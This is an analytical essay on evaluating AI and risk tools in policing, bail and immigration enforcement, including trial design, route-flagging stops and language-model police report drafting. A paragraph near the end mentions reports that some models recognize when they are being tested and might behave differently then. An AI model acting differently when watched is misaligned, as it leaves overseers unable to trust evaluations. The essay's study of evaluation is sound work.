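Explanations can increase trust without improving judgment. In a 2021 laboratory study by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw an AI's explanation were more likely to accept its answer, whether or not the answer was right. The participants answered test questions and rated reviews; they did not decide bail. But judges in the mid-Atlantic city saw the facts behind each score, and most still did worse than the tool. An explanation may be more useful to a defense lawyer, who has a reason to look for mistakes in it.

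Officials can easily satisfy a duty to give written reasons. In Kentucky, writing "flight risk" was enough. ICE's New York office still released almost nobody after it added a worksheet for recording reasons. No study has compared decisions with and without such a duty, but reasons are still worth collecting for later analysis.

Independent audits have the best record, at least for exposing problems, as reviews did with Chicago's heat list and Los Angeles's LASER program. No evidence shows whether audits lead to better decisions about individuals.

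Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that very few validation studies check calibration, meaning whether predicted rates match actual ones. Without this check, an auditor can't detect that a tool ranks people well but exaggerates everyone's risk, for instance by giving a 40% chance of rearrest to people whose true rate is 20%.

### How to test the tool and its overseers

A court could test a risk tool together with the oversight it plans to use:

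1. Calculate scores for a few months without showing them to judges, and record what the judges decide.
2. Randomly choose the cases in which judges see the tool's advice. If there are enough judges, keep a few from seeing it at all, in case the others apply what they learn from it to the rest of their cases.
3. Log the tool's version, the score, the recommendation and the decision in every case, including those where the judge saw no advice. When a judge overrides the tool, log the reason.
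4. Record missed court dates, new arrests and days in jail until each case ends.
5. After the trial, continue to withhold the advice in a random 10% of cases for as long as the court uses the tool.
6. Before the first case, publish the result that would end the program.

The 10% group would show whether the tool's effect lasts, which matters because the effects of risk scores faded in Kentucky and Texas. If the court handles 10,000 cases a year and releases about half the defendants, this group would be large enough each year to detect an effect of about five percentage points on the release rate.

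The main trial needs far more cases to detect a change in arrests than to detect a change in judges' decisions. The table assumes that judges see the advice in half of all cases and that the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real change.

| Outcome and usual rate | Change to detect | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Release without bail, 50% | 5 percentage points | 3,100 |
| New arrest, 25% | 2 percentage points | 14,700 |
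| New arrest, 25% | 1 percentage point | 58,800 |

Dane County completed about 3,700 risk assessments a year during its trial. At that pace, it would need less than a year to detect the change in release and about four years to detect a two-point change in arrests. Detecting a one-point change would take about 16 years, so a state would have to combine data from many counties.

The rule for ending the program should reflect the tool's purpose. A county that wants to jail fewer people could promise to keep the tool only if, after 14,700 cases, the share of defendants in jail has fallen by at least three percentage points and the 95% interval for the change in new arrests excludes a rise of more than two points. A tool with no effect on arrests would have about an 80% chance of passing the arrest test.

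The program should also end automatically if no results appear by a fixed date. Otherwise an agency may expand the tool's use years before it sees the results, as Dane County did. The agency should also have to run a new test whenever it changes the tool's recommendations. Without that rule, it could make a change like ICE's in 2017 and still rely on an evaluation done before the change.

### Measuring the quality of overrides

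Overrides toward release are the easiest to check. Suppose a judge releases 100 people in a year against the tool's advice, and 30 of them miss court or are arrested again. A court can compare that 30% with the rate for people with similar scores whom other judges released. But with only 100 cases, the judge's true rate could be from about 21% to 39%. After four years at the same pace, the range would narrow to about 25% to 35%, so a court should not reward or punish judges based on one year's figures.

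Overrides toward jail are harder to evaluate because of the selective labels problem. A court that assigns cases to judges at random can compare strict and lenient judges, as researchers did in the mid-Atlantic city.

Neither comparison shows whether judges notice faulty data, since a court rarely knows which of its real files contain errors. A court could test this with practice files, some containing planted mistakes such as another person's conviction. It would count how many mistakes judges caught and how many correct scores they wrongly rejected. It could also train a random half of its judges first and see whether they did better on the practice files than the rest. This would directly test the kind of oversight the AI Act requires, without putting any real defendant at risk.

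### Cost and the ethics of randomizing

Randomizing the advice is cheap. Dane County did it by giving judges the printout only in even-numbered cases. Most of the expense comes from linking court, jail and police records and paying independent analysts for several years. Small counties would need to share that cost, and they have too few cases to run a useful trial alone. The White House memo already encourages federal agencies to test the AI they buy, and the safeguards around it, in real-world conditions, but only "where practicable".

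Whoever pays for an evaluation should not control the results or their timing. PredPol's founders helped run the main trial of their own product, and the foundation behind the PSA asked for results from Iowa before most of the data existed.

The ethical objection to randomizing is that chance will affect some people's liberty. In Utah, where the PSA made judges more lenient, some people whose judges didn't receive it had to pay bail or stay in jail because of a random draw. But nobody knew beforehand which way the PSA would move decisions, and in Dane County it made the judge stricter toward people with high scores. Giving the tool to every judge at once would also have exposed people to an unknown effect and made that effect harder to measure.

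A trial is easier to justify if it randomizes only whether judges see the algorithm's advice. Every defendant should still get a judge's decision and have the same access to a lawyer and an appeal. Independent monitors should be able to stop the trial early if either group is clearly doing worse. The court should also announce the trial publicly, since people under arrest cannot freely consent.

Randomizing police visits to people on a heat list would be harder to defend, because the visits may be harmful. A city could instead randomize offers of help, as READI did when it had to choose who would get a place.

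Some tools can't be tested this way. Terrorist attacks are so rare that no trial of passenger screening could show whether it prevents them. An agency could still measure how many innocent travelers the system flags and how often reviewers clear them. But under Green's proposal, the agency would have to persuade the public to accept the system without proof that it prevents attacks.

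## Which lessons carry over to newer AI systems

Researchers have mostly tested weighted checklists and crime maps. Police and immigration agencies now also use software that searches records from many sources, and language models that write text. Researchers know far less about how these newer tools affect crime, jailing or the fairness of a case. The main randomized trial tested AI-drafted police reports and found no time savings.

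Whether the older results apply to newer systems depends on why so many of them showed no effect. If the scores predicted too poorly, a better model may succeed. If officials ignored good advice, or took actions that changed nobody's behavior, a better model will have the same problem.

### What agencies use in 2026

Watford reports that many police departments increasingly use AI to sort and search material they already hold, including body camera footage, jail calls, social media records and case files. In January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE and the Border Patrol, listed more than 200 AI uses that were running or in development. That was almost 40% more than six months earlier, according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*.

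Risk scores are still in use alongside the newer tools. Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis* reports that ICE uses a "Hurricane Score" and its older Risk Classification Assessment to decide whether to release people and how closely to monitor them. The Department of Homeland Security does not tell those people or their lawyers the tools' results.

Another ICE tool, ELITE, maps possible deportation targets and gives each address a confidence score. In *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, Laperruque (2026) describes an officer who testified in Oregon that a raid was based on an ELITE lead. The officer did not know what data had produced the lead.

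### Drivers flagged by their routes

The US Border Patrol uses cameras to record license plates on roads across the country, and an algorithm flags vehicles whose routes look unusual. An agent reviews the flag and may tip off local police, who then find a traffic violation to justify a stop. Officers call these "whisper" stops, because the stated reason conceals the tip. Tau and Burke (2025) revealed the program in an Associated Press investigation, *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*.

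In 2022, sheriff's deputies in Bexar County, Texas, stopped Alek Schott, who had driven from Houston to a town near the border, stayed overnight and driven back. They held him at the roadside for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. In September 2026 a federal jury found the county liable. The jury based its verdict on evidence that the alleged traffic violation never happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom, according to *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026).

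A false alarm can be expensive even without a conviction. Police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped a delivery driver at the Border Patrol's request, found no contraband and arrested him over the cash he was carrying. Prosecutors never charged him, but his employer told the AP that clearing his name and recovering the trailer cost about $20,000 in legal fees.

No outcome evaluation of the program appears to be public, and the anecdotes conflict. One former agent told Tau and Burke that the program found contraband 85% of the time once he learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another region knew of no successful interdiction based on plate patterns alone. The deputy who found nothing in Schott's car said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens".

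An 85% success rate would be extraordinary if it described every car the software flags. Suppose one driver in 1,000 carries contraband and the software flags 90% of those who do. Among a million drivers, it would correctly flag 900. For 85% of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about 159 of the other 999,000 drivers, or about one in 6,300. The agent was more likely describing the few cars he chose to have stopped, using whatever else he knew about them.

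The program's secrecy makes these claims hard to check. If a police report gives speeding as the reason for a stop, an analyst can't tell from it that a flag led to the stop. Agents and deputies also traded tips in a WhatsApp group. One participant set the messages to disappear, and the deputy who stopped Schott deleted the chat from his phone.

The cases that become public are a skewed sample, because a driver whom police search and release may never learn that there was a tip. Schott sued after deputies found nothing. Montana police stopped Kyle Olson over an obstructed license plate, and he learned the real reason because officers found marijuana and he faced charges. *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026) reports that during the case he received a document from a Border Patrol "Predictive Intelligence Targeting Team", which had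 examined his financial activity. The document describes an agent reviewing databases, which does not establish that an algorithm picked Olson out.

Cox found such teams in two of the Border Patrol's 20 sectors. The agency would not tell him whether there are others, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*.

### Language models that draft police reports

Axon, the largest maker of police body cameras, sells Draft One, which transcribes audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a draft report. The officer must edit the draft and confirm that it is accurate. In its publicity, Axon quoted an officer who said that users spent 82% less time writing reports.

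In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested that claim in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One, which then ran on GPT-4, and 43 to write reports as usual. For each of 755 reports, they measured the time between opening the file and submitting it. The ranges in the table are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Reports included | Average without AI | Estimated change with AI | 95% interval |
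|---|---|---|---|
| All 755 | 111 minutes | 30 minutes faster | 107 faster to 48 slower |
| All but the longest 5% | 47 minutes | 3 minutes slower | 4 faster to 10 slower |
| Under four hours | 51 minutes | 2 minutes slower | 6 faster to 10 slower |
| Under one hour | 30 minutes | No change | 3 faster to 4 slower |

The researchers committed in advance to analyzing all 755 reports, but the result is too imprecise to be useful. They chose the trial's size assuming that report times had a standard deviation of 47 minutes. The actual figure was about 519 minutes, presumably because some officers left reports open for many hours.

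Excluding the longest reports makes the estimates much more precise, though the researchers had not registered those cutoffs beforehand. They also analyzed percentage changes, a method that keeps every report but limits the influence of the longest. The 95% interval from this analysis runs from about 20% faster to 20% slower. Draft One may therefore have saved a little time, but far less than 82%.

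Adams and colleagues suggest that many officers already used templates for common incidents. Much of the work also consists of entering details about each witness and piece of evidence, which Draft One did not do. If this explains the result, a model that writes better prose would not save much time either, but one that also filled in the forms might.

About half of the officers who used Draft One, an AI tool that drafts police reports, believed it had saved them time, Adams says in RTI International's podcast interview *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026). A police chief who relied on their opinions would have reached the wrong conclusion. Manchester stopped using the tool in 2024, Techdirt reports, and so did Anchorage, Alaska. Police in Anchorage found that reviewing the drafts took as much time as they saved on writing, according to the digital rights group EFF. The drafts also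 left out anything an officer had seen but not said aloud.

Adams and others later tested the quality of the reports. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposes AI-drafted reports, 92 senior officers rated 80 reports without knowing that 20 of them came from Draft One. The officers could not tell which these were, and rated their overall quality about the same as the rest. But they rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate (p = 0.038), by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th.

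That result is a warning more than a firm finding. The reviewers rated five qualities, and multiplying the p-value by five to correct for this gives 0.19. They also judged how accurate a report seemed, not whether it matched the video. But they were equally willing to approve both kinds of report, so if the loss of accuracy was real, a supervisor's approval would not have caught it.

Evidence from England points the same way. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) studied a tool that Hertfordshire police used to turn video interviews with domestic abuse victims into witness statements. The tool added 18.5 minutes per incident, according to a summary by Adams that the ACLU quotes. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that the statements were also harder to read than those officers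 wrote, and that the evaluation found "hallucinations", or inaccurate AI output.

Both police forces tested early products, and language models have improved greatly since. Adams told KQED that the Manchester trial covered only one agency and one outcome at one point in time. Neither American study examined whether AI drafts affected charges, convictions or wrongful arrests. Most police departments could not run a similar trial alone, because about three-quarters of US agencies have fewer than 25 officers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*.

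### Judges and language models

Courts use AI, or have proposals to use it, to summarize documents, search case law, transcribe hearings and sort cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list these uses but leave them out of their review. They chose risk scores instead, partly because researchers can clearly check whether someone missed a court date, while the legal correctness of an opinion is much harder to measure.

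Bail advice from a language model can be checked against the same clear outcomes as a risk score. But the Dane County comparison with Llama 3 used past cases in which the judge never saw the model's answers, so it can't show how a judge would respond to them.

An AI summary of a case file could affect a judge's decision without recommending anything. If it omits that a defendant's earlier charge was dismissed, the judge may not know to ask about it. A court could test part of this effect by giving a random half of its judges an AI summary before all of them read the same long practice file, then counting how many in each half notice a decisive fact deep in the file. This would measure what judges notice, but not whether they rule better.

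### Problems that belong to the institution

Whatever the technology, police are likely to face more blame for ignoring a correct flag than for acting on a wrong one. A deputy who ignores a flag may later learn that the car was full of drugs, while one who searches an innocent driver rarely hears about it again. The Bexar County verdict is an exception, and more verdicts like it could give police a reason to be skeptical of tips.

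Officials may have even less room to doubt a tool if their agency treats its output as final. Bennie Thompson, a senior Democrat in Congress quoted by Laperruque, said ICE officials had described an apparent match from the agency's face recognition app as "definitive" and said an officer could ignore a birth certificate showing US citizenship. An officer who trusted the birth certificate over the app would then also be going against the agency.

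Newer systems also still serve conflicting aims. A Texas deputy is supposed to enforce traffic law, but the Border Patrol wants the car searched for contraband. A police department may buy a report-drafting tool to save time, while courts need the reports to be accurate. The Manchester trial measured speed because that was the product's main selling point, but even if the tool saved time, it could have made cases worse.

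The selective labels problem also affects software that flags drivers. Police search only some of the cars it flags, so the program produces no information about what unsearched cars were carrying. If the Border Patrol updated the software using only these search results, it could learn that some suspicious routes were harmless, but not that it had overlooked a common smuggling route.

Gaps in surveillance data can also mislead officers. *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over* (Stanley, 2026) describes a September 2025 stop in which an officer told Grace Knowles, who was on a road trip, that her travel patterns were suspicious. He thought she was lying about having been in New Orleans because his system had no record of her license plate there. She showed him a pamphlet from a museum she had visited. The officer said he worked for the FBI, so this may have been a different program,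 but the same mistake could happen with any system that treats a missing record as evidence.

AI-drafted reports could create a new kind of feedback loop. If a later tool uses police reports to predict who is dangerous, it will learn partly from another model's descriptions. For example, a hypothetical drafting tool that tends to describe nervous people as "evasive" could raise their risk scores, even if no officer would have chosen that word. Agencies would struggle to detect such a loop unless they kept the original drafts.

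Finally, a tool may succeed at its immediate task without changing anything that matters to the public. If it helps police seize a smuggled load, the smugglers may send another. Even if a drafting tool saves an officer 20 minutes, the benefit depends on how the officer uses that time.

### Where the comparison with older tools breaks down

The best reason to expect more from newer systems is that they can use far more information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that machine learning improves most on older methods when it has rich data such as text, audio or video. A language model could read some of the case-file facts that helped the better judges in the mid-Atlantic city outperform the tool they were given. Null results from a nine-item score may understate what a system that reads the whole file could do.

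This argument has a limit, because whether a person returns to court depends partly on what happens after the hearing. A defendant may lose a job or start using drugs again, and a model can't get that information from a file written beforehand.

Newer systems may also be useful for work other than prediction. Chohlas-Wood (2026), a former director of analytics for New York City's police, argues in *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform* that reforms in the city have stalled partly because they require overworked staff to examine cases more closely and consider alternatives. If AI did some of the reading, staff might find a place in a treatment program, or an error in a criminal record, before the hearing instead of after it. The trials of risk scores are weak evidence for or against such uses.

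Other differences make newer systems harder to supervise. A judge who doubts a PSA score can check the facts behind it against the record, but a language model that drafts a police report is helping to write the record that the prosecutor, defense lawyer and judge will all use. Although the officer was there and can correct the draft, Adams expects officers to remember less about an incident if they review a report instead of writing it. He bases this on experience and general research about writing and memory, not on a test of officers' testimony.

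Researchers could measure how often judges overrode a pretrial tool because courts kept both the tool's recommendation and the judge's decision. EFF reports that the original text from Draft One, which uses AI to write police reports, disappears when the officer closes the window. A department that keeps only the final report can't tell whether the officer edited the draft carefully or just signed it.

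A fixed formula gives the same defendant the same score in a trial and in daily use, but a language model might behave differently if it detects a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that some recent models appear to recognize when they are being tested. A model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily change its behavior, and software built for police or courts may not recognize tests at all. Still, agencies should be cautious about relying only on practice cases, which a model might recognize as artificial. They would learn more from a trial on real cases, with officials shown the tool's output in a randomly chosen portion of them. They may also need a new trial when the vendor replaces the model.

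### How much could better prediction achieve?

Suppose a new model could predict perfectly which defendants police would arrest again, and that 250 out of 1,000 defendants would be arrested if the court released them without bail. Researchers estimated that cash bail changes the behavior of only 5% of all defendants in Dane County. At that rate, a judge who ordered cash bail for exactly those 250 people would prevent 50 arrests, and the other 200 would still happen.

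If the court ordered bail for 250 people at random, without a forecast, it would prevent about 12 arrests. Perfect prediction would prevent about 38 more. This gain is much larger than the PSA could have achieved in Dane County, which supports the view that the old trials don't show the limits of better tools.

But the court could do equally well by finding a more effective response. Suppose some form of support would prevent a new arrest for 20% of all defendants instead of 5%. The court could offer it to 250 people at random, without any prediction, and still prevent 50 arrests. With both this support and a perfect forecast, it would prevent 200.

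Better prediction could matter more for detention decisions than for bail decisions, because detention changes behavior far more than bail does. But each wrong prediction could also keep someone in jail for months.
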